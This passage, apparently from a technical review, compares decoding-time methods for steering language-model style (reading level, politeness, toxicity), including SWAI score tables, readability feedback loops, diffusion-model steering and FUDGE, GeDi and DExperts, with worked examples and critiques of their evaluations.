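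Some of this is expected, since SWAI adds to the logits of exactly these tokens. The reduction for the other levels is also expected, because each extra elementary word takes the place of some other word. The analysis confirms that the bias is still present in the text after sampling, but it can't show that a reader would find the text easier. The figures for prompting are more informative, because they suggest that the base model hardly changed its vocabulary in response to the instruction.

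The strength of the bias, δ, also matters. On reading level with the 8B model, An and colleagues tried values of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, which multiply the odds of the favoured tokens by 2.7, 4.5, 7.4 and 12.2. Accuracy and F1 were both highest at 1.5. An and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between steering strength and text quality.

A stronger push towards a level made the text less likely to get that level's label. One likely reason is that the text starts to break down, and the judge must then choose the lower label. That would hurt the intermediate and advanced targets while leaving elementary accuracy high. Separate results for each level at each δ would show whether this happened. The sweep left out δ values below 1.0, where a weaker bias might work nearly as well and change the text less.

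### What the judge rewards

The instructions for GPT-4o, the judge, list greetings, gratitude, apologies, "could" and "would", and "please" inside a sentence as signs of politeness. The highest-scoring polite tokens in SWAI's table include "Thanks", "please", "Would", "Hi", "could" and "sorry". The two lists overlap because both reflect how people express politeness, but the overlap also means that SWAI can do well by inserting words the judge is told to look for, even if a reader might find three of them in one request insincere.

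The accuracy figures fit this concern. In the January version, the judge matched the human labels on 72.0% of the original requests but found the intended label in 77.2% of SWAI's. An and colleagues suggest that steering can express a style more cleanly than the original data does. The difference could also come partly from SWAI's larger share of neutral targets, which the judge labels more reliably than the other two labels.

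The January version's accuracy results for its judge, GPT-4o, exactly match those An and Han report for GPT-5-mini, including the precision, recall and average confidence for every class. Two different models would almost never produce identical results, especially with different instructions for politeness, so one of the papers probably names the wrong model. GPT-4o's accuracy on both tasks will remain unclear until someone repeats the check.

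To avoid relying on one judge, An and colleagues also had a Gemini model and human raters label some of the outputs. The reported percentages suggest that Gemini labeled about 54 texts and the human raters labeled 17 per reading level. With 17 texts, changing one label moves the result by 6 percentage points, and an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about 17 points. Checks this small would reveal a judge that was badly wrong about SWAI's outputs, but not one that scored them 10 points too high.

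Neither kind of label measures whether the rewrite still tells the same story. The main results include perplexity but no measure of meaning. For one topic, "Amazon", An and colleagues print an example at each level and mark the words that ranked first only because of the bias. These include "forest", "other" and "also" in the elementary text, and "exploitation", "prosperity" and "inhabitants" in the advanced one. Marked words occur throughout the texts, so the bias often changed which word the model ranked first.

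However, the three examples are about different things. The elementary text is an appeal to save the rainforest, the intermediate one discusses how a company took over the word "Amazon", and the advanced one describes a conflict between environmentalists and capitalists. The elementary text states that a third of the forest has gone, and soon afterwards that 80% of all tropical forests may be lost within 20 years. It ends by stating that there are rainforests outside Africa, but places them "in other parts of Africa".

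An and colleagues chose these examples for readability and present them only as illustrations. A small base model can make such mistakes without any steering, so the examples don't show that the bias caused the mistakes. The elementary text still reads like something for beginners, so a judge asked only about style would count it as a success, even though a teacher would have to rewrite it.

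## Biases that depend on context or on a running readability score

The scores in SWAI's table stay the same whatever text comes before. Two methods from 2026 recalculate the bias at every step. One uses the tokens that usually follow the last two in a collection of texts, and it mostly made the output worse. The other uses the reading level of everything written so far, and it brought small open-weight models closer to a requested school grade than GPT-5.4 came with a prompt alone.

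### Matching the last two tokens

An n-gram is a run of n tokens. Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, counted runs of one, two and three tokens in texts with a distinctive style. The counts give three estimates of how likely a token is to come next. P1 ignores the context, P2 uses the previous token, and P3 uses the previous two. A program combines them and adds the result to the model's logit:

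new logit = logit + λ × (0.1 × ln P1 + 0.3 × ln P2 + 0.6 × ln P3)

The steering strength, λ, ranges from 0 to 1. P3 has the largest weight because longer sequences are more specific to a style. At each step, the program changes the logits of only the tokens that its tables list for the current context.

Ahmed built n-gram tables from an English translation of *Don Quixote*, from 200,000 news headlines and from 200,000 abstracts of scientific papers. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, continued 20 opening lines at 14 values of λ, using greedy search. Ahmed measured style by the perplexity of the output under the n-gram tables and fluency by its perplexity under TinyLlama, where lower is better for both.

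| Style and method | Style perplexity | TinyLlama perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| *Don Quixote*, no steering | 4,751 | 43.4 |
| *Don Quixote*, λ = 0.1 | 3,578 | 21.1 |
| *Don Quixote*, prompting | about 1,110 | 7.6 |
| News headlines, no steering | 1,698 | 43.4 |
| News headlines, training with LoRA | about 110 | about 1.4 |

Steering improved on the unsteered model only with *Don Quixote* at a λ of 0.1. For headlines and abstracts, every λ above 0 made the style score worse. At the highest λ values, the headline tables pushed TinyLlama's perplexity above 25,000. Prompting for Cervantes's style worked much better than the best n-gram setting. LoRA also did much better on headlines, although its perplexity of 1.4 is low enough to suggest repetitive text.

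Even the one success is weak evidence, because a few of the 20 openings seem to dominate the averages. Ahmed prints the *Don Quixote* outputs for one opening, and TinyLlama's perplexity on them never rises above 2.9. The average at a λ of 1 is over 2,400. A change in one or two texts could produce the whole improvement at a λ of 0.1.

The same outputs raise doubts about the style score, where lower is better. Steering with a λ of 0.4 halved the score from 784 to 393, but the text repeated the same few sentences about rain, salt and waves. The prompted text scored better still, at 172. It has a knight with a sword, but the narrator sits on a grandparent's porch and writes in modern English.

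### Why the bias may push the style away

Ahmed's explanation is that two tokens of context are too few, so a strong bias promotes tokens that fit the last phrase but not the whole text. Headlines and abstracts also come from many authors, which leaves fewer stable patterns to copy.

The printed formula may also be a cause, though Ahmed doesn't discuss it. A probability can't be greater than 1, so its logarithm is never positive. The program adds these logarithms to the logits of tokens that occur in the style corpus and adds nothing to the rest, which makes tokens from *Don Quixote* less likely relative to tokens that don't occur there.

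As an invented example, suppose the last word is "thou". In the corpus, "art" often follows it (P1 = 0.001, P2 = 0.4, P3 = 0.5), "is" rarely does (P1 = P2 = P3 = 0.01), and "pizza" never occurs.

| Next token | Change in logit at λ = 1 | Change in logit at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| art | −1.38 | −0.14 |
| is | −4.61 | −0.46 |
| pizza | 0 | 0 |

At a λ of 1, the odds of "art" against "is" rise 25-fold, as intended, but its odds against "pizza" fall by three quarters. At a λ of 0.1, the odds of "art" rise 38% against "is" and fall only 13% against "pizza", which the model would hardly ever choose here anyway. This could be why only a weak bias helped.

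Without steering, 82.6% of the generated tokens were among the 5,000 most common in the headlines. A bias towards headlines should raise that share, but at a λ of 0.9 it fell to 45.4%. The formula as printed predicts a fall, though loops of a few unusual tokens could have contributed, and Ahmed's code may differ from the formula.

Applying the formula to every token would be a fairly simple repair. Ahmed's smoothing already gives unseen tokens a tiny probability, so "pizza" would then receive by far the largest penalty. The repaired method would still favour phrases that are common in all English, such as "of the", because, unlike SWAI's table, it never compares the style corpus with other text. Until somebody tests a corrected version, Ahmed's results count more against this formula than against using context.

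### Steering by the grade so far

Bialik and Cummings, in *Toward Grade-Aligned Educational Text Generation with Training-Free Readability Steering*, use a feedback loop. Their program repeatedly measures the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which depends on words per sentence and syllables per word, and corrects the text when it drifts. At each step, it does the following:

1. It calculates the grade of the text so far and compares it with the target.
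2. If the error is within a set tolerance, it leaves the logits alone.
3. Otherwise, it takes eight candidate tokens, looks three tokens ahead for each, and calculates how many grades closer to the target the text would be.
4. It limits that figure to between −1.5 and 1.5, multiplies it by 4 and adds the result to the candidate's logit.

This example of one step uses a target of grade 5, a tolerance of 0.5, invented starting probabilities, and three candidates instead of eight. The text so far ends with the unfinished sentence "The water then flows into rivers". Counting that sentence, the text has 48 words, 72 syllables and 4 sentences, so its grade is 6.79. That is 1.79 above the target, which exceeds the tolerance.

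| Candidate and look-ahead | Grade afterwards | Grades closer to target | Added to logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **.** It moves | 5.77 | 1.02 | 4.06 | 30% | 96.5% |
| **and** then lakes | 6.74 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 50% | 3.4% |
| **transporting** sediment downstream | 7.89 | −1.10 | −4.41 | 20% | 0.01% |

The full stop easily outscores the other candidates because it immediately shortens the average sentence. This intervention is much stronger than SWAI's. Adding 4.06 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by 58, whereas SWAI's fixed bias multiplies them by 4.5. The largest possible addition, 6, multiplies them by about 400.

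The bias weakens as the text grows, because each new word changes the average less. If the text were ten times as long with the same averages, the same full stop would bring the grade only 0.12 closer to the target, and its odds would rise by a factor of 1.6. Because the program corrects the average over the whole text, a passage that starts too hard can reach its target by ending too easy. A teacher would probably notice the change halfway down the page, but the final readability grade wouldn't show it.

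### How close the passages came

Bialik and Cummings tested the method on 30 prompts for school texts at grades 3 to 12, including 20 for new passages and 10 for easier versions of existing ones. They ran each of the four instruction-tuned models, which had between 3 and 24 billion parameters, at three temperatures. For comparison, they gave the same prompts to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and MagicSchool, an AI service for teachers.

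| System | Average error in grades | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, no steering | 1.945 | 1 |
| Steering, tolerance of 1.0 | 0.930 | 2.5 times as long |
| Steering, tolerance of 0 | 0.671 | 5.2 times as long |
| Steering, best tolerance for each model and temperature | 0.649 | varies |
| GPT-5.4, prompting | 1.828 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro, prompting | 1.832 | |
| MagicSchool | 2.552 | |

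Steering reduced the error for all 12 combinations of model and temperature. The main reported error, 0.649, is slightly too low because Bialik and Cummings chose the best tolerance for each combination on the same 30 prompts they used to report results. This choice made little difference, since the error is 0.671 with a tolerance of 0 throughout.

Selection matters more for the best single result, an error of 0.233 from Mistral Small 24B. This was the lowest error among nine settings for that model, so a new set of prompts would probably give a higher one. In that run, all 30 passages came within one grade of the target, compared with 7 of GPT-5.4's passages.

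A bigger problem is that the program steers with the same formula used to score its output. It can recalculate the grade at every step, while GPT-5.4 had to estimate the grade without a calculator. The low error shows that the program can control sentence length and syllable counts, which is useful if a school requires a particular Flesch-Kincaid grade. It is much weaker evidence that a fifth-grader would find the passage easier, since the program can reach the target grade by ending sentences early.

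Bialik and Cummings had a language model rate the accuracy of the rewritten passages. The average ratings stayed between 4.0 and 4.3 out of 5 with and without steering, so the loop probably didn't badly damage the content. But they didn't compare the ratings with human judgments, and they didn't report a second measure of reading level, such as a score based on how familiar the words are, which would have been a better test.

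Some of the steered passages were also far too long. In its best setting, Mistral 7B wrote 173% of the requested length, or 519 words for a 300-word reading. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 101%, and the three commercial systems wrote between 95% and 100%. Bialik and Cummings don't give separate lengths for the unsteered models, so Mistral 7B may write too much even without steering.

Both researchers list an affiliation with QuestionWell, whose reading tools compete with MagicSchool's. This calls for caution about the comparison with MagicSchool, but less about the comparison with and without steering, which others can repeat using the published settings. QuestionWell's *Your AI Tool Promised Grade-Level Reading. Did You Check?*, a marketing test with five passages per tool, reports an average error of 4.72 grades for MagicSchool. About half of that came from one passage, which contained a 118-word sentence.

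### How well prompts work alone

GPT-5.4's error of 1.8 grades fits other evidence that models often miss a requested reading level, especially for young readers. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Generating Expository Elementary Science Text* (2026) reports that four models from 2024 and 2025 all failed to write suitable first-grade texts. According to *Classroom AI* (2026), no single prompt consistently produced the intended grade level.

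More detailed prompts help. *Using AI-Generated Text in Reading Class?* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama wrote several grades above the requested third- and ninth-grade levels. The study's lead author, Linling Shen, told Schwartz that models are now more accurate, but that Shen still specifies the grade, how often particular words should appear, and some definitions to include. Bialik and Cummings' comparison may therefore understate what GPT-5.4 could do with a more detailed prompt, and OpenAI has released newer models since.

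The type of detail in the prompt matters too. When Rabih and colleagues named only the CEFR level in their prompts for Arabic essays, the similarity to the reference profiles was 0.74. Rules for sentence structure raised it to 0.91, while a list of suitable words lowered it to 0.65. (They attribute the 0.91 to word lists in their abstract, but to the sentence rules in their detailed results.) These figures compare averages over all essays at a level, so single essays could differ much more from the profiles. Essays meant for B1 were still closer to B2.

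MagicSchool similarly added sentence lengths to its instructions, such as 12 to 15 words for grades 3 to 5, after an outside test in which 66% of 100 third-grade texts were at the right level (Rohlfs and O'Keefe, *How we evaluate and improve grade-level alignment in MagicSchool*, 2026). The figure was 87% for social studies but only 35% for science, where technical terms are harder to avoid. The company's own larger test found that 70% to 100% of texts from other tools were at the right level, but it used a readability rubric, so these percentages can't be compared with errors in Flesch-Kincaid grades.

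Prompting looks much better when the goal is a maximum reading level rather than an exact one. In *Bridging the Health Literacy Gap for Patients With Oral Cancer* (2026), chatbots rewrote hospital information to a maximum grade level of 6.9. The rewrites averaged 3.8 for Claude, 4.7 for ChatGPT and 5.0 for Gemini, all within the limit. If 6.9 had been the exact target, Claude would have missed it by 3.1 grades. On SMOG, another readability formula, the same rewrites scored between 7.1 and 8.0, above the limit.

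### Rewriting the finished text

A program can also measure the readability of a complete draft and prompt the model to revise it. This works with commercial models that don't allow logit steering, because it needs no access to the logits. Revision can also change a difficult first sentence, which steering can't do once the model has generated it.

In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) average the scores from four readability formulas and define five target bands, from grades 6–8 to grades 14–20. If a draft's score is outside its band, the program prompts the model to replace words, restructure sentences or do both. It keeps an edit only if enough of the original names, numbers and keywords remain and the score moves into the band or closer to its middle. It stops after five rounds.

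A single prompt put 21.1% to 31.6% of passages in the right band, depending on the model. The loop put 92.5% to 98.8% there, after fewer than two rounds on average. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini both ways, and its share rose from 31.6% with a single prompt to 92.5% with the loop.

The two tests weren't quite the same task, because the single prompts asked for new passages, while the loop started from existing ones, some of which may already have been close to their target. The single prompts also produced surprisingly large errors, with passages for the top two bands coming out beyond grade 21, 8.6 to 11.6 grades above the middle of the band. A better prompt might have narrowed the gap between the two methods considerably.

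The loop uses 8,754 to 19,605 input and output tokens per accepted passage, while a 600-word passage is only about 800 tokens long. The loop's content check can also miss errors. A rewrite that lost half of the names but kept every number and keyword would score 0.775, above the general threshold of 0.72. Zhou and colleagues point out that changing "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent" would also pass.

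Repeated revision can gradually change a text's meaning. In *HIT-YOU at TSAR 2025 Shared Task*, Shimada, Bian and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 simplify texts to a target CEFR level and revise them until a trained difficulty predictor assigned them that level. Of 200 outputs, 129 passed without revision, 54 passed after revision, and 17 never passed. Among the texts that needed revision, similarity in meaning to the original fell from 0.85 to 0.79.

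Like Bialik and Cummings, Zhou and colleagues score their texts with the same measure that guides the program. They acknowledge that their success rates are "close to tautological" as evidence about difficulty for readers. The competition that Shimada and colleagues entered shows how far such a score can differ from human judgment. *Findings of the TSAR 2025 Shared Task on Readability-Controlled Text Simplification* (Alva-Manchego, Stodden and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three best entries had a typical error of zero CEFR levels. The winning team generated up to 120 versions of each text, and several teams selected versions with the same predictor that the organisers used for scoring.

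English teachers had written their own versions at the same levels, and the predictor rated these 0.6 levels away from their targets. The leading programs came closer, but it seems more likely that they were better at getting the right score from the predictor than at judging what learners can read. Finding out would require testing learners' comprehension of the texts, which none of these teams did.

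## The same score table in diffusion language models

SWAI generates text from left to right, so a bias can affect only the words that come after it. Diffusion language models can fill in text in any order. An and Han adapted SWAI's score table to these models in a method called DLM-SWAI. DLM-SWAI controlled reading level much better than prompting did, but controlled politeness only slightly better.

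### Writing by filling in blanks

A masked diffusion model learns by guessing hidden tokens. During training, software hides a random share of each text, and the model predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, used this approach to train LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters. To write an answer, a program does the following:

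1. It places a row of blanks after the prompt.
2. The model computes logits for every blank at once and predicts a token for each.
3. The program keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities, called the most confident ones, and turns the rest back into blanks.
4. The model predicts the remaining blanks again, using the kept tokens as context, and the process repeats until no blanks are left.

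An and Han used 128 passes and limited outputs to 128 tokens for reading level, 64 for toxicity and 32 for politeness. They therefore tested reading level on a paragraph at most, while An and colleagues used SWAI to generate articles of up to 1,000 tokens.

They tested the instruction-tuned versions of LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025, *Dream 7B*) started Dream from the weights of Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model, and later tuned it on 1.8 million pairs of instructions and responses.

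### A larger bias for a higher score

SWAI adds 1.5 to the logit of every favoured token, however high its score. In DLM-SWAI, the bias grows with the score:

bias = λ × score, with any score above 8 counted as 8

The steering strength, λ, is 0.7 for LLaDA and 0.5 for Dream. The program adds the bias at every blank in every pass.

"People" has the highest elementary score, 13.67. The program counts this as 8, so the bias on LLaDA is 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, which multiplies the token's odds by about 270. If "people" had a 0.1% chance of filling a blank and no other logit changed, its chance would rise to 21%. SWAI's bias would raise it to only 0.4%.

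An and Han tried several limits on the politeness requests, and 8 gave the best accuracy. They explain that a lower limit removes useful differences between scores, while a higher one lets outliers dominate. The next table shows the largest bias LLaDA can receive for each reading level.

| Target | Highest score | Bias | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 13.67, counted as 8 | 5.6 | 270 |
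| Intermediate | 3.12 | 2.2 | 9 |
| Advanced | 6.95 | 4.9 | 130 |

The intermediate level gets by far the weakest bias. Only four of its tokens score above 2, so nearly all the others receive a bias below 1.4, which is less than SWAI gives every favoured token. Elementary text was much easier to produce than text at the other two levels on both models.

### The bias also changes the order

The program uses the model's confidence to decide which blanks to fill first, and it calculates that confidence after adding the bias. A high-scoring token can therefore enter the text earlier and influence everything the model fills in later.

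Suppose the text is "Loggers said the forest was" followed by two blanks, and the target reading level is advanced. "Being" has a score of 6.95 and starts with a 10% chance of filling the first blank. The figures other than the score are invented, and only the logit for "being" changes.

| | Without the bias | With the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Best token for the first blank | still (40%) | being (94%) |
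| Best token for the second blank | large (60%) | large (60%) |
| Token the program keeps | large | being |

Without the bias, the program keeps "large", and the model then fills the blank before it with "still", giving "the forest was still large". With the bias, the program keeps "being", and the model predicts the second blank again. "Was being large" is unnatural English, so a participle such as "cleared" becomes much more likely.

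An and Han argue that this is how a bias on single tokens such as "being" and "-ed" can lead to passives and other advanced grammar. The example also shows that the bias risks changing the meaning of the text, because "the forest was being cleared" makes a different claim from "the forest was still large".

They support this explanation by noting that DLM-SWAI beat activation steering, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filling order. A direct test would use the biased logits to choose the tokens and the original logits to choose which blanks to fill.

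*Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that order matters. The researchers changed only which predictions the program kept, not the logits. The program ranked each prediction by both its confidence and how much a sentiment classifier's score fell without that token. With the same number of passes, the average score for the target sentiment rose from 0.35 to 0.63 on LLaDA and from 0.30 to 0.71 on Dream. Filling the blanks in random order had a much smaller effect and damaged fluency more.

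DLM-SWAI uses the same strength in every pass, which may be inefficient. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) found in *Steering Without Breaking* that topic, sentiment and style form at different times, and that on Dream all three form in the last quarter of the process. Steering mainly in the passes where an attribute was forming gave better text in 82% of comparisons at equal levels of control. They steered activations, so a logit bias might behave differently.

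### Reading level and politeness

An and Han compared DLM-SWAI with prompting and with activation steering. Their version of activation steering computes a direction from contrasting sets of prompts and adds it to the model's activations in every pass. These are the accuracies for LLaDA, based on labels from GPT-5-mini.

| Attribute | Prompting | Activation steering | DLM-SWAI |
|---|---|---|---|
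| Reading level | 34.9% | 40.5% | 56.5% |
| Politeness | 63.2% | 31% | 64.0% |

On Dream, DLM-SWAI beat the better of the two alternatives by 35.0 points for reading level and 7.9 for politeness.

The reading-level gains are too large to be chance, but chance could explain the politeness gains. An and Han tested 200 randomly chosen examples. If that means 200 outputs per method, the margin of error on a difference is about 9 points, which is larger than DLM-SWAI's politeness lead on either model. They also chose some of DLM-SWAI's settings using the politeness data, which gives it a small advantage there.

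For politeness, a prompt is the better first thing to try with an instruction-tuned model. It needs no labelled texts or access to the logits, and on LLaDA it did about as well as the score table. SWAI's much larger lead on politeness came from base models. An and Han also note that instruction-tuned models can often be polite when asked.

When Zhou and colleagues prompted LLaDA and Dream for a particular sentiment, topic or style, the text stayed fluent, but the prompts gave limited control, especially over style.

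Newer diffusion models may also follow prompts better, which could reduce DLM-SWAI's lead over prompting on reading level. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that its instruction-tuned 8B model averages 67.1 on seven tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, compared with 60.2 for Dream and 54.5 for LLaDA. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scales diffusion language models up to 100 billion parameters.

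### A weak activation baseline

Activation steering did worse than prompting in three of An and Han's four tests of reading level and politeness. They conclude that adjusting token probabilities is a more stable way to control diffusion models. Other results suggest that activation steering did worse partly because of the version they used.

Zhou and colleagues also added a fixed direction to the activations, but they tried 20 strengths and reported the best. On Dream, a classifier's average confidence that the text had the target attribute rose from 31% to 96%, compared with 54% for prompting, while fluency fell from 3.75 to 2.96 out of 5. On LLaDA, the same technique reached only 53% and did worse than prompting.

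*ILRR* (Avrahami and Nachmani, 2026) had more success on the base version of LLaDA. In each pass, it runs the model on a reference text with the desired attribute and moves the new text's activations towards those of the reference. With 20 harmless reference texts, this reduced the share of toxic continuations on 791 highly toxic prompts from 40.9% to 8.0%, compared with 13.2% when generating four continuations and choosing the best. DLM-SWAI is simpler because it needs only a table lookup, but An and Han's comparison doesn't show that it controls diffusion models better than activation steering in general.

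### Toxicity

The toxicity results are mixed. In this table, the last two columns give the average Perspective score.

| Method | Accuracy, toxic target | Accuracy, non-toxic target | Overall accuracy | Score, toxic target | Score, non-toxic target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 30.0% | 83.0% | 56.5% | 0.393 | 0.124 |
| Activation steering | 3.5% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 0.184 | 0.201 |
| DLM-SWAI | 15.4% | 92.5% | 54.0% | 0.244 | 0.146 |

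Prompting had the best overall accuracy because it was better at producing toxic text on request. Few people want toxic text, so the non-toxic results matter more. When the target was non-toxic text, DLM-SWAI produced more texts labelled non-toxic, but prompting had the lower average toxicity score. This could happen if a few of DLM-SWAI's texts had very high scores.

The comparison doesn't include the models without steering. Instruction-tuned models already tend to avoid toxic text, so it isn't clear how much any of the three methods reduced toxicity. Activation steering scored slightly higher on toxicity when the target was non-toxic than when it was toxic, another sign that this version wasn't working properly.

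### Fluency and meaning

DLM-SWAI had the lowest perplexity in five of six tests, including both toxicity tests. Each cell below gives perplexity (lower is better) followed by BERTScore (higher is better).

| Test | Prompting | Activation steering | DLM-SWAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream, reading level | 92.4 / 0.080 | 150.0 / 0.178 | 47.4 / 0.237 |
| Dream, politeness | 49.2 / 0.331 | 50.6 / 0.505 | 44.6 / 0.492 |
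| LLaDA, reading level | 40.3 / 0.185 | 90.0 / 0.186 | 43.1 / 0.193 |
| LLaDA, politeness | 44.8 / 0.312 | 49.1 / 0.398 | 44.0 / 0.369 |

Small differences in perplexity mean little because perplexity depends on both how far the text is from normal writing and how varied it is, measured as entropy. *Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) shows that reducing entropy by 0.1 lowers perplexity by almost 10%, even if the text gets no closer to normal writing. DLM-SWAI's perplexity advantage over prompting for politeness on Dream is about that size, and DLM-SWAI could easily make text less varied because it keeps favouring the same tokens. The gap for reading level on Dream is probably too large to explain this way.

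Perplexity is especially unreliable on LLaDA. In one set of Zhou and colleagues' tests, constant steering made the text repetitive. Perplexity still improved from 7.1 to 5.3, while fluency ratings from a language model fell from 3.56 to 2.20 out of 5.

The BERTScores for reading level are low for every method. They appear to be rescaled so that unrelated texts score around 0. Prompting on Dream scored 0.080, so its outputs may have been mostly unrelated to the source, which would make Dream's 35-point gain less impressive.

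An and Han's printed examples also lose content. One source sentence is a question about whether "Amazon" makes the reader think of the forest, the river or the retailer. The elementary version is "When people talk about Amazon, they think about different things." It includes "people" and "they", which both receive the maximum bias, but leaves out the question and all three meanings. The intermediate version is about a dispute over an internet domain. Only the advanced version keeps the question, and it hardly changes the style.

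### Human ratings

Three people also sorted DLM-SWAI's outputs by reading level. The table shows how often each of them chose the intended level.

| Target | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 80% | 100% | 95% | 91.7% |
| Intermediate | 30% | 85% | 55% | 56.7% |
| Advanced | 35% | 85% | 60% | 60.0% |

The raters saw texts in groups of three and knew that each group had one text at each level. Someone who always recognised the elementary text and guessed the other two would average 50% on both intermediate and advanced. The raters' averages for those levels are only slightly higher, and only Rater 2 could clearly tell them apart. The results are good evidence that DLM-SWAI can simplify text, but weak evidence that it can produce a particular level above elementary. The raters were also told to ignore corrupted or repetitive text, so their ratings don't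 show whether a teacher could use the texts.

### Collapse at high strength

Accuracy on politeness kept rising as An and Han increased λ, even after the text stopped making sense. At a λ of 2, a question about whether a date was for the arcade or Wii version of a game turned into "for you please" followed by "for you" over and over. The maximum bias at that strength is 16, which multiplies a token's odds by about 9 million. A token with a one-in-a-million chance would then have a 90% chance if no other logit changed.

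"For", "you" and "please" are among the most polite tokens in SWAI's table. GPT-5-mini was instructed to judge politeness separately from fluency, so it could label incoherent text containing these words polite. An and Han therefore ignored the rising accuracy and chose the highest λ at which each model still wrote coherent text.

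## Control signals from trained classifiers and auxiliary language models

FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts, three methods from 2020 and 2021, get their control signal from a trained classifier or a second language model. Unlike a score table, these models can take the text so far into account, so they can raise a word's probability in one sentence and lower it in the next. But they slow down generation and take more work to set up.

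### Predicting how the text will end

Suppose a chatbot has written "Your idea is", and a program is steering it away from toxicity. Suppose also that, for the next word, the model gives "great" a probability of 40%, "wrong" 40% and "stupid" 20%.

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier to estimate, from an unfinished text, the probability that the finished text will have the desired attribute. It then multiplies the language model's next-token probabilities by these estimates. This follows Bayes' theorem, with the classifier's estimate in place of the true probability.

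| Next token | Model's probability | Predicted chance of a non-toxic text | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 40% | 95% | 38% | 55.9% |
| wrong | 40% | 70% | 28% | 41.2% |
| stupid | 20% | 10% | 2% | 2.9% |

After "Nobody here thinks your idea is", a good classifier might give "stupid" an 85% chance of leading to a non-toxic text, so the word would keep most of its probability.

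A classifier that steers generation must judge unfinished texts, but an ordinary classifier is trained on complete ones. Yang and Klein therefore trained theirs on every prefix of each labelled text, giving each prefix the label of the whole text, so a 30-token text provides 30 training examples.

Their poetry test shows what prediction adds. GPT-2 had to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with a ten-syllable line that had the right rhythm, rhymed with the first line and ended a sentence. For a line ending in "fear", the program wrote "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." It could have used "clear" two syllables earlier, but the line would then have been too short. A table has no entry for the number of syllables left. With FUDGE, 44% of the lines met all three conditions, compared with 21% after further training and none without steering. (Shakespeare's own lines scored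 45%, so the automatic checker was rather strict.)

FUDGE can also combine attributes by adding their predicted log-probabilities. This assumes that the attributes are independent given the text so far, but stylistic attributes often aren't. Easy texts tend to be informal, so multiplying the chance of "easy" by the chance of "formal" would overestimate the chance of both.

### Comparing two labels or two models

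Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, used a small language model instead of a classifier. They trained it on labelled texts with the label placed in front, so that it learned to write differently after each label. At each step, the program runs this model on the text so far, once with the "non-toxic" label and once with the "toxic" label. If both classes are equally common, the chance that the text is non-toxic is:

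chance = P(text with non-toxic label) / (P(text with non-toxic label) + P(text with toxic label))

The program raises this chance to the power ω, which sets the steering strength, and multiplies the result by the main model's probability. It also removes some of the candidates with the lowest chances.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, trained two separate language models. The "expert" learns from text with the desired attribute, and the "anti-expert" learns from text with the opposite one:

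new logit = logit + α × (expert's logit − anti-expert's logit)

Since adding to a logit multiplies a probability, this multiplies each token's probability by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to the power α.

The table shows both methods applied to "Your idea is", with the same auxiliary probabilities, a strength of 1, and the assumption that these words are equally likely under both labels.

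| Next token | Non-toxic label or expert | Toxic label or anti-expert | GeDi's chance | After GeDi | DExperts' ratio | After DExperts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 45% | 5% | 90% | 63.2% | 9 | 89.8% |
| wrong | 30% | 30% | 50% | 35.1% | 1 | 10.0% |
| stupid | 2% | 38% | 5% | 1.8% | 0.05 | 0.3% |

Both methods nearly eliminate "stupid", but DExperts favours "great" over "wrong" by a factor of 9, compared with only 1.8 for GeDi. This is because GeDi weights each word by a probability, which can't exceed 100%, while DExperts uses a ratio with no upper limit. At the same strength, DExperts therefore more strongly promotes words typical of the expert's training text, even when the alternative is harmless.

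GeDi's calculation also includes the words already written. Krause and colleagues average the evidence from all the words over the text's length, which made the method more reliable for texts of different lengths. Because of this averaging, each new word has less effect as the text grows, much as a new word changes an average reading grade less in a longer text.

Both methods compare two sources of text because using only one would also steer the output toward that source's subject matter. When Krause and colleagues generated text directly from a model trained on movie reviews, it tended to turn any prompt into a movie review. Comparing positive and negative reviews mostly cancels out words like "cinematic", which are about as common in both. This doesn't work as well for SWAI's toxicity table, because its toxic text resembles conversation and its non-toxic text resembles news. Liu and colleagues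 avoided the problem by taking both kinds of text from the same collection of online comments.

### Training and running costs

| Method | What someone must train | Extra work at each step | Context it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | A classifier, on pieces of labelled text | One prediction per candidate, for up to 200 candidates | The text so far and how it is likely to end |
| GeDi | One language model, on text with labels in front | Two runs of that model | The text so far, including how well earlier words fit each label |
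| DExperts | Two language models, one for each class | One run of each model | The text so far, when scoring the next token |

Reward-augmented decoding, a 2023 method, is similar to FUDGE, but its reward model gives each candidate continuation a score instead of a probability. The method adds a multiple of that score to the candidate's logit.

FUDGE makes up to 130,000 predictions for a 650-token article. This is practical with a small left-to-right classifier, which stores its computations for the text so far and processes only the new token. A bidirectional classifier has to process the whole text again for every candidate token.

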